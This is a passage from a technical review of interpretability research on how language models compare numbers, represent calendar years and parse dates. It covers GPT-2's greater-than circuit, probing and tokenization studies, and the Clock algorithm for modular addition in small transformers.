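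Hanna and colleagues tested the whole circuit by giving its connections the normal prompt and the rest of the model the 01 version. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the original, and the cutoff sharpness rose to 8%. When they swapped the inputs, so that only the circuit received the 01 version, the probability difference fell to −36.6%.

The score was negative because the circuit responded as if the war had begun in 1701, not because GPT-2 had switched to choosing years before the start year. The circuit therefore favoured endings early in the century, most of which are wrong for later start years.

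The first test left everything that feeds the seven heads intact. With the longer version of the circuit, the probability difference was still 71.5%, although the signals that help determine where the heads attend (their queries) also came from the normal prompt. Other circuits of similar size and location did very badly if they left no path intact from the start year through the heads and MLPs to the logits. If at least one path remained, each additional component shared with the original circuit improved the result.

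### Years in order, but perhaps not used

The vectors that enter the MLPs lie along a curve in order of the start year when plotted on their first two PCA directions. The output of head 7.10 has the same order, but the output of head 7.8, which is not in the circuit, does not. Much of this order already exists in the token embeddings, although 02 to 09 form a separate group there.

Hanna and colleagues removed the PCA directions and saw little change in performance, which suggests that the MLPs do not simply use a year's position on this curve to raise the probability of the years further along it. The linear erasure described earlier had a larger effect, but still left a probability difference of 64.7%.

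The 17 points lost in the second test suggest that linear information about the year contributes to the behaviour. Most of the behaviour must depend on something else, such as information in the heads' output that a linear probe can't read, or a route outside those heads. The order may help the MLPs, but the experiments don't establish that it does.

### Where else GPT-2 uses the circuit

Hanna and colleagues tried other prompts to find out whether the circuit is specific to their template. The third column gives the share of GPT-2's behaviour that remained with only the original circuit intact:

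| Prompt | What GPT-2 favours | Original circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The [noun] started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17 | Later years | 98.8% |
| The price of that [luxury good] ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17 | Higher prices | 88.9% |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17 | Later years | 67.8% |
| The [noun] ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17 | Later years, wrongly | Over 90% |
| The [noun] lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7 | Higher numbers, wrongly | Over 90% |
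| 17YY is smaller than 17 | YY itself, wrongly | Not used |
| 1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16 | Endings on both sides of YY | Not used |

For the list of rising years, adding MLP 7 and two more heads brought the figure to 90.3%. GPT-2 seems to use similar components for similar tasks, with some additions.

GPT-2 wrongly uses its greater-than circuit on two prompts that call for a smaller number. For example, an event that started in 732 BC must end in a year with a lower number, yet GPT-2 gives higher ones. Disrupting the circuit improved its answers to these prompts. The circuit would give a good answer to "17YY is smaller than 17", but GPT-2 relies on other components and repeats YY.

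The circuit is also active when neither direction is correct. After a short list of random years from one century, GPT-2 mostly predicted a year later than the last one listed. This tendency weakened as the lists got longer, and when they contained 20 years, about half of its predictions were earlier. GPT-2 may therefore tend to predict a later year by default when the text resembles a span or a list.

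### A lookup table or a comparison?

The circuit could work without a general representation of order. There are fewer than 100 start years, so the MLPs could have memorised which endings come after each one. The heads would pass "32" to the MLPs, which would look up the endings that follow it.

Hanna and colleagues argue against a general mechanism, citing the weak evidence that the ordered vectors matter and GPT-2's failure at related operations such as less-than. That failure isn't decisive, because a circuit could compare numbers properly and still only be able to raise the probability of the larger ones. The error with BC dates doesn't settle the question either. It shows that GPT-2 uses the circuit in the wrong context, which could happen whether the circuit uses a lookup table or a real comparison.

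Neighbouring start years activate the same transcoder features, which is evidence against a table with a separate entry for every year. But the features would still fit a coarser table whose entries cover overlapping ranges of years. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability, because it works for wars, prices and lists but fails on closely related tasks. A more direct test would be to train a model on text with no spans starting in certain years. If the model still put the cutoff in the right place for those years, a table of memorised spans couldn't explain it.

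### Automated searches for the same circuit

Hanna and colleagues decided step by step which paths to patch. This takes too long for many tasks or large models. Automatic circuit discovery (ACDC) patches connections one after another and discards each one whose patching changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. Edge attribution patching is faster because it estimates the effect of every connection from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes.

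These estimates can be wrong when the real change is large. A variant that uses integrated gradients averages the estimates over several points between the two inputs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compared the two versions on several tasks in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. Where the results clearly differed, the variant's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better.

Researchers also use the greater-than circuit to test new methods. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of GPT-2's attention heads. This network describes each output with a few active features. Five of the ten training prompts were normal, like "The AI war lasted from 2024 to 20", and five had an impossible century, like "The AI war lasted from 2024 to 19". They counted a head as part of the circuit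 if many of its features appeared only with the normal prompts.

The method ranked the heads of the known circuit above other heads more reliably than ACDC did, and took less than 15 seconds. But it only measures differences in activations and doesn't test what the heads cause, so a head that detects an impossible century could also stand out. It also covers only attention heads, not the MLPs that compare the years.

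High agreement with the 2023 circuit also doesn't prove that a method has found the right heads. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) used a reference list of eight heads that includes 6.1, although Hanna and colleagues found that head only with the list of rising years. With all MLPs left intact, the probability difference was 76.8% with the reference heads and 76.1% with the heads found by the new method. If different sets of heads do almost equally well, the exact list is less certain than the overall route from the start year through some heads to the late MLPs.

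*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) measures this kind of variation by how many connections the discovered circuits share. Its tests include the greater-than task in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

Many automated methods also keep or discard a connection for the whole sentence, regardless of token position, even though MLP 10 matters at the last token and has no year to compare at the word "war". *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) treats each position separately. On the greater-than task, its circuits reproduced GPT-2's behaviour about as well as those from edge attribution patching, with orders of magnitude fewer connections.

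The same work used two measures of faithfulness. The usual one divides the circuit's probability difference by the full model's. A stricter one checks whether the circuit and the full model give the same top answer. If GPT-2's top answer is 35 and the circuit's is 60, the circuit can score well on the first measure and still fail the second.

### Larger models, earlier training and fewer layers

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for greater-than circuits in Pythia, a family of open models with versions saved throughout training. They studied models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each saved version, they used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients to look for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

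All but the smallest model ended up about equally good at the task, and above 160 million parameters, larger models didn't learn it noticeably faster. The ability appeared after roughly 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens, just after induction heads formed. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. In "1732 to the year 17", it would find the first "17" and raise the probability of "32", as the heads in GPT-2's circuit also do. Successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11", appeared at about the same time.

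Individual heads kept changing after that. In Pythia-160M, the main successor head lost its role late in training while another head took on more of it, but performance stayed stable. Larger models also had more components in their greater-than circuits on average. The correlation with model size was 0.9, though it comes from only a handful of model sizes.

Tigges and colleagues conclude that findings from small models can carry over to larger ones and to other stages of training. For the greater-than task, their evidence covers only performance, circuit size and types of attention head. They didn't track how the MLPs compare years. They did test whether the algorithm stays the same, but only on another task, in which the model has to work out which of two people receives an object.

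In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) examined DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate the 12-layer GPT-2. GPT-2 gave 85.5% of its probability to later years, and DistilGPT-2 gave 75.0%. Head 4.1 of DistilGPT-2 had almost the same attention pattern as head 9.1 of GPT-2, with an average correlation of 0.945. The circuit for identifying the recipient of an object wasn't preserved in the same way, and accuracy on that task fell from 94.8% in GPT-2 to 35.2% in DistilGPT-2.

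Faumi and Sumanathilaka interpret the matching heads as a mechanism that moved to an earlier layer in the smaller model. A simpler explanation may be that head 4.1 is a copy of head 9.1 that changed little. DistilGPT-2 began training with copies of half of GPT-2's layers, and the two heads have the same number within their layers.

Their account of the circuit also differs from that of Hanna and colleagues. They include head 1.5, which Hanna and colleagues don't, and attribute the comparison to attention heads, while the 2023 experiments pointed to MLPs. They say they haven't verified the full chain from the start year to the answer. The study shows that six layers are enough for the task, but it doesn't show that both models solve it in the same way.

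### Price ranges in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) first wrote down algorithms that would solve a comparison task, then tested whether a model's activations behaved like the steps of one of them. They used Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained to follow instructions. They told it to say yes only if an item costs between, for example, 3.50 and 8.50 dollars, and then gave it a price. It answered 85% of these prompts correctly.

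They tested four possible algorithms:

- **Lower bound:** the model stores whether the price is above the lower bound and checks the upper bound later.
- **Both bounds:** it stores one yes-or-no result for each bound and answers yes if both are positive.
- **Midpoint:** it calculates the middle of the range, here 6.00, and checks whether the price is within half the range's width, here 2.50.
- **Whole range:** it stores the two bounds as a single item and compares the price with it at the end.

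All four always give the right answer, so the model's answers alone can't distinguish them. Wu and colleagues therefore copied parts of the activations from one prompt into another. Suppose the first prompt has a range of 3.00 to 8.00 and a price of 2.00, so the answer is no. In a second prompt, the price is above the lower bound. If part of the activation stores whether the price is above the lower bound, copying that part from the second prompt into the first should change the answer to yes, because 2.00 is already below 8.00.

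The researchers didn't know which part to swap, so they trained a rotation of the 4,096-dimensional activation space to find it and the number of dimensions needed. They then counted how often Alpaca's answer after a swap matched the algorithm's prediction. At the best location, the two matched 90% of the time for the lower bound and 86% for both bounds, compared with about 50% for random directions. The midpoint and whole-range algorithms reached 70% and 72%, compared with about 60% for random directions.

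A search this flexible can find directions that produce the desired answers by accident. In a LLaMA model with random weights, it reached a match of up to 69%, about what always giving the more common answer would score. But those directions failed completely when the researchers changed the prompts, while those found in Alpaca still worked. Directions trained on the range from 5.49 to 8.49 gave a 95% match on the range from 2.51 to 5.51. The match also stayed at about 83% when the researchers put irrelevant text before the instruction or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", so the directions encode more than a preference for the word "yes".

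Changing the stored result in Alpaca changed the answer as predicted, so these swaps provide the causal evidence that the probes of Yuchi and colleagues lacked. They don't show which algorithm Alpaca uses, because the lower-bound and both-bounds versions did almost equally well and the true algorithm might not be among the four.

The study also doesn't explain how Alpaca compares the price with each bound. It finds the results around layer 10, just after the price in the prompt, but doesn't identify the heads or neurons that compare the digits. Hanna and colleagues identified such components in GPT-2 but found no single stored result of a comparison. GPT-2 may not need one, because it is given only the start year and has to raise the probability of many possible endings at once, while Alpaca is given a price and two bounds and has to output one of two words.

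## How do models represent calendar years and work with dates?

Alpaca can check a price against two bounds using only the numerals, but a year means more than its numeral. The number 1945 is one more than 1944 and ends in 5, but the year 1945 is also associated with events such as the end of the Second World War. The numerals also don't show that 1945 is in the past and 2045 is in the future. People write about some years far more than others. Every year from 1700 to 2020 is among the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia, whereas few texts mention 2317.

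### Reading dates from names

A model can recall a date when the prompt contains no numeral at all. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama 2 models names such as "Cleopatra" and "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody". They took the activation at the last token of each name and trained linear probes to predict the date. The last two columns give the fit (R²) on names left out of training:

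| Names | Number | Date to predict | 7B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Death, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release, 1950 to 2020 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| New York Times headlines | 28,389 | Publication, 2010 to 2020 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average date. If the songs, films and books were evenly spaced over the 70 years, an R² of 0.885 would mean a typical error of about seven years.

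The probes' fit improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Small neural network probes had no clear advantage over linear ones. Asking for the release date in the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the probe noticeably worse.

A probe could predict dates fairly well even if the activations encoded only the century in which a person lived, because it could learn one date for each century. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes without any examples from a given century, decade or year, then tested them on that period. For each example, they measured error as the share of other examples whose predicted dates were closer to its true date than its own prediction was, so guessing would give 0.5. In the 70B model, leaving out the period raised this error only from 0.115 to 0.119 for historical figures, from 0.105 to 0.122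 for songs, films and books, and from 0.182 to 0.200 for headlines.

The probes generalised less well across kinds of work. When the researchers left all books or all films out of the training data, the average error for that kind rose from 0.159 to 0.271. The probes still predicted mostly the right order. The researchers attributed the errors to a shift in the predicted dates, which arises because books, films and songs are not equally common in every decade.

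To find out whether the model uses this information, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. Some of these neurons tracked dates well on their own. The activation of one, in layer 19 of the 7B model, had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They prompted the model with "[title] by [creator] was written in 19" and fixed this neuron's activation at a range of values to see how the prediction changed.

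They present their interventions as strong evidence that the model uses the features. But changing one neuron doesn't test the direction the probe found, which combines thousands of activation entries. The model also only has to recall a date, so the test doesn't show whether it can calculate with one.

### Why years lie on a curve

A linear probe can read dates even if the years don't lie on a straight line. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada and colleagues explain why years should lie on a curve. They start from simple word embeddings, in which each year is one word. Each pair of words has a score:

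score = 2 × (r − 1) ÷ (r + 1)

Here r is the rate at which two words occur together divided by the rate expected by chance. A pair scores 0 if the words occur together at the chance rate (r = 1) and 1 if they do so three times as often (r = 3). Training adjusts the word vectors until the dot product of any two (the sum of the products of their matching entries) is close to the pair's score.

In Wikipedia, the score for two years depends mainly on the gap between them and falls roughly exponentially as the gap grows. If the score is 1 for a year with itself and shrinks by 63% for every 160 years, the vectors for two years are about 0.35 apart for a gap of 10 years, 0.96 for 100 years and 1.30 for 300 years. On a straight line, the distance for 300 years would be 30 times the distance for 10 years. Here it is less than four times as long, so the points must lie on a curve.

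The mathematics also gives the shape of the bend. If the years from 1700 to 2020 run from −1 to 1, each main direction of the embeddings is a wave with this height:

height = √(2σ ÷ (1 + σ²k²))

The number σ describes how slowly the score falls as the gap grows. Faster waves have a larger k, so slow waves are the tallest. In the example, σ is 1. The tallest wave has a period of about 495 years and rises from the 1730s to the 1980s. The next has a period of about 306 years, peaks around 1860 and is lowest near both ends of the range. These two waves form a horseshoe when plotted against each other.

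A linear probe can weight these waves so that their sum is nearly a straight line. Each added wave brings the sum closer to straight, and Karkada and colleagues confirmed the predicted improvement on Wikipedia embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020. This explains how Gurnee and Tegmark's probes could read dates even if the model has no straight timeline.

These waves have much longer periods than the circles that encode a number's last digit, which have periods of 2, 5 and 10. Gemma 2 2B, a language model with single-digit tokens, shows signs of both. Its activations on prompts such as "In the year 1776" formed the predicted curve, but the activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 were also similar to one another because those years end in the same two digits.

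The curve of embeddings also has kinks at the years of the two world wars, because so many Wikipedia articles discuss those years that the score no longer depends only on the gap.

Karkada and colleagues prove their results only for simple word embeddings, so the match with Gemma is an empirical observation. Real co-occurrence data also violate one of their simplifying assumptions. As a result, their theory usually predicts the waves' relative heights correctly but not their absolute heights. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory from evenly spaced sequences to other symmetries and uses it to reproduce the spherical arrangement of celestial objects in language models.

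### Distance from the present

The theory distinguishes years only by their neighbours, so it doesn't treat the present as special. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do, by adapting the similarity ratings that Marjieh and colleagues had used for plain numbers. They asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1, which gave a million ratings per model. They then repeated the task with the word "number" in place of "year".

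They compared the ratings with three distances between years i and j:

- **Logarithmic distance:** |log i − log j|
- **Edit distance:** the number of character edits between the two numerals
- **Reference distance:** |log|R − i| − log|R − j|| if both years are on the same side of the reference year R, and log|R − i| + log|R − j| if they are on opposite sides

With R = 2025, the reference distance between 2015 and 2020 is log 10 − log 5, or about 0.69. The distance between 1615 and 1620, also five years apart, is only about 0.01. The formula thus compresses the distances between years far from the present, as Weber's law would if the quantity were how long ago each year was.

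These are the shares of variation that each distance explained in the eight larger models:

| Model | Years: logarithmic | Years: edit | Years: reference | Numbers: logarithmic | Numbers: reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45% | 40% | 54% | 63% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48% | 37% | 45% | 71% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | 44% | 58% | 71% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 42% | 58% | 76% | 59% |
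| Qwen2.5 72B | 28% | 30% | 31% | 54% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 40% | 43% | 43% | 62% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 54% | 47% | 63% | 79% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37% | 44% | 42% | 79% | 58% |

In the four smallest models, no distance explained more than 23% of the variation in the year ratings.

Llama 3.1 70B's ratings give the clearest support for the idea that the present has a special role. When the prompt said "year" instead of "number", the reference distance explained more of the ratings and the logarithmic distance explained much less. The model therefore treats 1874 differently as a year than as a number. GPT-4o's ratings are harder to interpret because the reference distance also best fitted its ratings of plain numbers, even though plain numbers have no present to serve as a reference.

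Li and colleagues estimated each model's reference year separately by finding the stretch of neighbouring years that the model rated as least alike. They found a fairly clear year for five models: 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2012 for Qwen2.5 14B, 2020 for Qwen2.5 72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. They still fixed the reference year R at 2025 for all models, arguing that a fitted value would also reflect other properties of the numerals. The fits therefore can't show which year a model treats as the present. Most of the million pairs lie far from 2025, so moving R by ten years would probably change the results little.

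The reference formula gives odd results near the present. The distance between 2024 and 2026 is zero, because log 1 = 0, and the formula is undefined for 2025. It also makes 2015 and 2035 as far apart as 1925 and 2024. Li and colleagues didn't test the plain difference between years. Logarithms are nearly linear over this range, so their logarithmic distance is nearly proportional to the plain difference, but they didn't compare the reference distance with an uncompressed version that also starts from 2025.

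A model could produce these ratings without any sense of the current date. Recent years appear in more texts and with more distinct events, so a model has more information to tell them apart. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in three embedding models, which turn text into vectors rather than give ratings. Years in the distant past and the future lay close together, and future years were especially alike. Li and colleagues suggest that this structure in the training text contributes to the ratings.

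### From number to year across the layers

Li and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the three distances from the residual stream at the last token of the rating prompt. In the smaller Llama models, the probes mostly found logarithmic distance. In Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, reference distance became easier to read in later layers, until it was about as easy to read as logarithmic distance. In the Qwen models, logarithmic distance appeared in early layers and reference distance in the middle layers. Near the last layer, reference distance was easiest to read, while logarithmic distance became much harder to read.

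Li and colleagues interpret this as the model representing a year first as a number and then as a point in time. However, the model prepares its rating at the last token, so late activations must contain information about that rating, which correlates with reference distance in most of the larger models. The late probes may therefore partly be detecting the rating the model is about to give.

The evidence from neurons is weaker. Li and colleagues labelled the same digits "Year" or "Number" and selected the MLP neurons that were consistently more active with "Year". These made up between 0.67% and 1.71% of neurons and were mostly in the middle and late layers. In several models, the average activation of the top 1,000 was lowest at one particular year and rose towards the past and the future. In the best-fitting layer of Qwen2.5 72B, distance from 2025 on a logarithmic scale explained 76%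 of the variation in this average for past years.

That figure comes from the best of many layers, again with 2025 as a fixed reference. The researchers didn't switch the neurons off or change their activations, so the results are correlational. Neurons that respond to the label "Year" may not affect the model's judgments of how far apart two years are.

### How tokenizers cut up dates

A full date combines a month, a day and a year, but tokenizers often don't split it along those boundaries. For example, 27 October 1606 is 10271606 when written with the month first. OLMo splits this into 10|27|16|06, while Llama 3 and GPT-4o split it into 102|716|06. The middle token, 716, contains the second digit of the day and the first two digits of the year, so the model has to separate them to recover the day or the year.

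Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, measure this with a fragmentation ratio. They compare a model's tokens with an ideal split into month, day and year, here 10|27|1606:

F = 0.10 × split + 0.10 × lost separators + 0.05 × extra tokens + 0.30 × θ

"Split" is 1 if the tokenizer cuts any of the three parts and 0 otherwise, and "lost separators" is 1 if it loses the slashes or dashes and 0 otherwise. The last term, θ, is 0 if the two sets of tokens are the same and 1 if they have none in common. Llama 3's tokenizer cuts the parts, adds no tokens and shares none with the ideal split, so its ratio is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40.

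For single-digit tokens, the formula gives 0.65 because there are five extra tokens. The published value is 0.55, which matches the formula without the penalty for splitting the date's parts. Either way, single-digit tokenization scores as more fragmented than 102|716|06, although no single-digit token mixes a day with a year. The formula also doesn't account for the advantage that single digits had in the arithmetic experiments described earlier.

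To test the effect on accuracy, Bhatia and colleagues assembled 6,500 questions. Some asked for a fact tied to a date in a passage, such as which team a footballer played for on a given day. Others asked whether two differently written dates were the same, and the rest required date arithmetic, such as finding the date 10,000 days before 5/4/2025. Models answered 88 to 97% of the same-date questions correctly, but only 24 to 65% of the date arithmetic questions.

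Across six models and four periods, accuracy was lower where fragmentation was higher (a correlation of −0.61). Three of the models show how the two varied over time, with the fragmentation ratio first and accuracy second:

| Model | Before 2000 | 2000–2009 | 2010–2025 | After 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.15, 49% | 0.14, 62% | 0.07, 74% | 0.25, 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29, 45% | 0.28, 49% | 0.27, 50% | 0.30, 43% |
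| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.58, 59% | 0.55, 65% | 0.49, 67% | 0.58, 56% |

OLMo's results are consistent with the idea that fragmentation causes errors, but Llama's aren't. Llama's tokenizer splits dates from all four periods to almost the same degree, yet its accuracy is about eight points lower on future dates than on current ones. Training data contains much more about 2015 than about 1650 or 2150, which could lower accuracy on unusual dates however they are tokenized. Model size also matters, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model beats Llama in every period even though its tokenizer fragments dates about twice as much.

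Separators seem to help models work with dates. Llama 3 scored 50 to 53% on formats such as 27/10/1606 and 35 to 40% on dates without slashes or dashes. A slash keeps the day and year in different tokens, much as commas kept digit groups aligned in GPT-3.5's sums. But the results by format may contain errors, because Qwen's accuracies on the three formats without separators match a smaller Qwen model's to two decimal places for three of the time periods.

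### Putting the fragments back together

If the pieces of a date arrive separately, the model has to combine them somewhere. Bhatia and colleagues gave four Qwen2.5 models pairs of dates in different formats and trained a linear probe at each layer to tell whether the two dates were the same. They recorded the first layer at which the probe reached 80% accuracy:

| Model | 1600–2010 | 2010–2025 | After 2025 |
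|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Layer 12 | Never | Layer 12 |
| 1.5B | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 15 |
| 3B | Layer 8 | Layer 21 | Layer 8 |
| 7B | Layer 4 | Layer 17 | Layer 4 |

They conclude that larger models recover dates from fragments earlier. This holds when the two larger models are compared with the two smaller ones on past and future dates, but not on dates between 2010 and 2025. Those dates are the least fragmented and the ones that models handle best, so the probe should succeed earlier on them if it measures recovery from fragmentation.

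Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the model needs extra layers to recombine the "20" at the start of current years. That seems unlikely for Qwen, which splits every year into single digits. The difference may come from how they built the pairs. Two random dates between 1600 and 2010 nearly always have visibly different years, such as 1643 and 1871, so a probe can succeed by detecting that the digits don't match. All years between 2010 and 2025 begin with 20, so the probe has fewer differences to use.

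The researchers also tried to trace the order in which Llama 3 combines the fragments. For the prompt "Is 03122025 a valid date?", they considered sequences of the tokens 031, 220 and 25 and the answer "yes". They used the logit lens to find the layer and position where each item became a likely next token. They also replaced tokens in the prompt and measured how far the probability of each item fell. They combined these measurements into a score and used it to select the most plausible sequence.

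The winning path was 25, then 220, then 031, then "yes", all in layers 26 and 27. For most of 100 dates in six formats, the path didn't follow the year, month, day order in which the researchers assume people read dates. They describe the model as combining fragments in a flexible order that depends on the format.

This is hard to accept as a description of the model's computation because the scoring method partly builds in the kind of path it finds. It adds points for paths that follow the order of the prompt or move to later layers, and subtracts points for large jumps. A fragment can also become a likely output in the logit lens without helping the model judge the date. Patching the activations of 220 alone would test more directly whether the answer depends on it. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't rigorously evaluated the method or the fragmentation ratio.

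### Tokens or an ordered timeline?

If models can repair fragmented dates, something else may limit their accuracy. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) compares fragmentation with temporal linearity, its term for how well a linear probe can read calendar values from a model's activations. The team included all three researchers from the 2025 study.

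The researchers translated 750 English questions into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa and wrote each in four date formats, which gave 15,000 questions. Some formats used the Islamic or the Chinese lunar calendar. The questions covered date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events, and the models had to answer without worked examples. The researchers chose new weights for the fragmentation ratio based on how severe people judged different splits to be. They measured linearity for years using activations for 1990 to 2024.

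These are the correlations with accuracy across models, where the study gives them:

| Language | Fragmentation (date arithmetic) | Temporal linearity (all tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| English | −0.17 | 0.77 |
| Chinese | Weak | 0.75 |
| German | Weak | 0.44 |
| Arabic | −0.89 | 0.34 |
| Hausa | −0.97 | 0.10 |

Models with more fragmented dates did much worse in Arabic and Hausa. Fragmentation mattered little in English and Chinese, where models with more readable dates did better. In a regression on 285,000 answers from 19 models, fragmentation was likewise the stronger predictor in Arabic and Hausa, while linearity was stronger in English, German and Chinese combined.

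Training data could explain the difference between Hausa and English. Gemma 3 splits "Oktoba", the Hausa word for October, into three tokens but keeps "October" as one. The web text that the researchers used to compare languages contains 300 gigabytes of English and 0.3 gigabytes of Hausa. A model sees fragmented English dates often enough to learn how to combine the pieces, but it has few chances to learn this for Hausa. Because the correlation is weak in English, fragmentation is also a less convincing explanation for the differences in the 2025 study, which used mostly English-language date formats.

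The evidence on linearity is weaker than the size of the regression suggests, because the 285,000 answers come from only 19 independent models, each with one set of activations per language. Better training may make years easier to read from a model's activations and also make its answers more accurate, without one causing the other. Nobody changed the activations to test this. The measure also doesn't establish that years lie on a straight axis, because a probe can read them from a curve.

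Some of the scores are also puzzling. Qwen3 14B answered 19% of the English questions correctly, while the smaller Qwen3 4B answered 55% correctly. GPT-4o scored higher in Arabic (71%) than in English (54%), although the study classes Arabic as a low-resource language. The models had to answer directly, and GPT-4o graded the answers. In a check, its grades matched the human majority 87% of the time. Differences in how models phrase their answers may explain part of the results. Bhatia and colleagues call the findings correlational and caution that two languages can't represent all those with little training data.

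### Subtracting one year from another

To work out how old someone born in 1912 was in 1954, a model has to subtract. Within one century, it can use just the last two digits, so 54 − 12 gives 42, or 41 if the birthday hasn't come yet. From 1968 to 2003, it also has to add 100 for the change of century, because 3 − 68 gives −65 and the difference is 35. Counting from BC to AD is another exception because there is no year 0, so only nine years separate 5 BC from AD 5.

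The curve of historical years is poorly suited to exact arithmetic. A probe with a typical error of seven years can place a song in roughly the right decade but can't give a person's exact age. Because the curve bends, a step of ten years also points in a different direction in 1750 than in 1950, so a model couldn't use one fixed vector to add ten years to every date.

The number helix is a better candidate for calculating exact differences. In GPT-J, it worked almost as well as the real activation when the model subtracted 23 from a number. A model could use the same representation for the last two digits of a year, but Kantamneni and Tegmark tested only plain numbers. GPT-2's year-span circuit doesn't show whether models do this, because it can make later years more likely without calculating the number of years between two dates.

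Neither of the two date benchmarks gives a separate score for subtracting years. Their date arithmetic includes harder problems, such as counting back 10,000 days, which require accounting for month lengths and leap years, so a model can fail these and still subtract 1912 from 1954 correctly. The models in both studies also date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems, particularly those that write out intermediate steps or pass the dates to a calendar program.

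## What algorithms do small transformers trained only on arithmetic learn?

A small transformer trained on one arithmetic operation uses its weights only for that operation, which makes its algorithm easier to study than that of a pretrained model, which subtracts 1912 from 1954 using layers and neurons that also handle grammar, history and everything else in its training text. Researchers can also generate as many problems as they like, know every right answer, and check a proposed algorithm against the whole network. For modular addition, they have worked out nearly the entire calculation.

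### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 4 attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. The input is "a b =", where a and b are numbers from 0 to 112, each a single token, and the output is the remainder of a + b after division by 113. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible problems and tested it on the rest.

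The trained network places the numbers on circles. On each circle, the number n sits at the angle

w × n, where w = 2πk/113.

The whole number k is the circle's frequency. Going from one number to the next moves the point k/113 of a turn around the circle. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

For example, 70 + 60 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. On the circle with k = 14, 70 is 14 × 70 = 980 steps from the start. Eight full turns of 113 steps make 904, so 76 steps remain, which puts 70 at 242.1 degrees. By the same method, 60 is at 156.1 degrees. The two angles add up to 398.2 degrees, or 38.2 after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle for 17.

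The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle, not the angle itself, so it can't simply add two angles. It has to multiply sines and cosines, following two identities from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 70, the cosine is −0.468 and the sine is −0.884. For 60, they are −0.914 and 0.405. The two formulas give 0.79 and 0.62, the cosine and sine of 38.2 degrees. An attention head can compute the products in these formulas because it multiplies the vector it copies by an attention weight, and both can depend on the input numbers. Two of the four heads do this approximately, and the MLP completes the calculation.

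The last step gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) never change, so the output weights can store them. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. But one circle barely separates 17 from 25 when k = 14, because those numbers are 8 × 14 = 112 steps apart, one short of a full turn. The network therefore adds up the scores from all five circles. If they all counted equally, three of the candidates would score as follows:

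| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues called this procedure Fourier multiplication, but most later work calls it the Clock algorithm.

The researchers had other evidence besides the spikes in the spectrum. A weighted sum of the five waves accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network clearly worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When the researchers kept only the five, the loss (the training error) fell by 70%, so the rest had been noise. They also removed the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the sines and cosines. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73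 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

### Late generalisation

The network took time to find this algorithm. It soon got every training problem right but failed on new ones. Its accuracy on new problems rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

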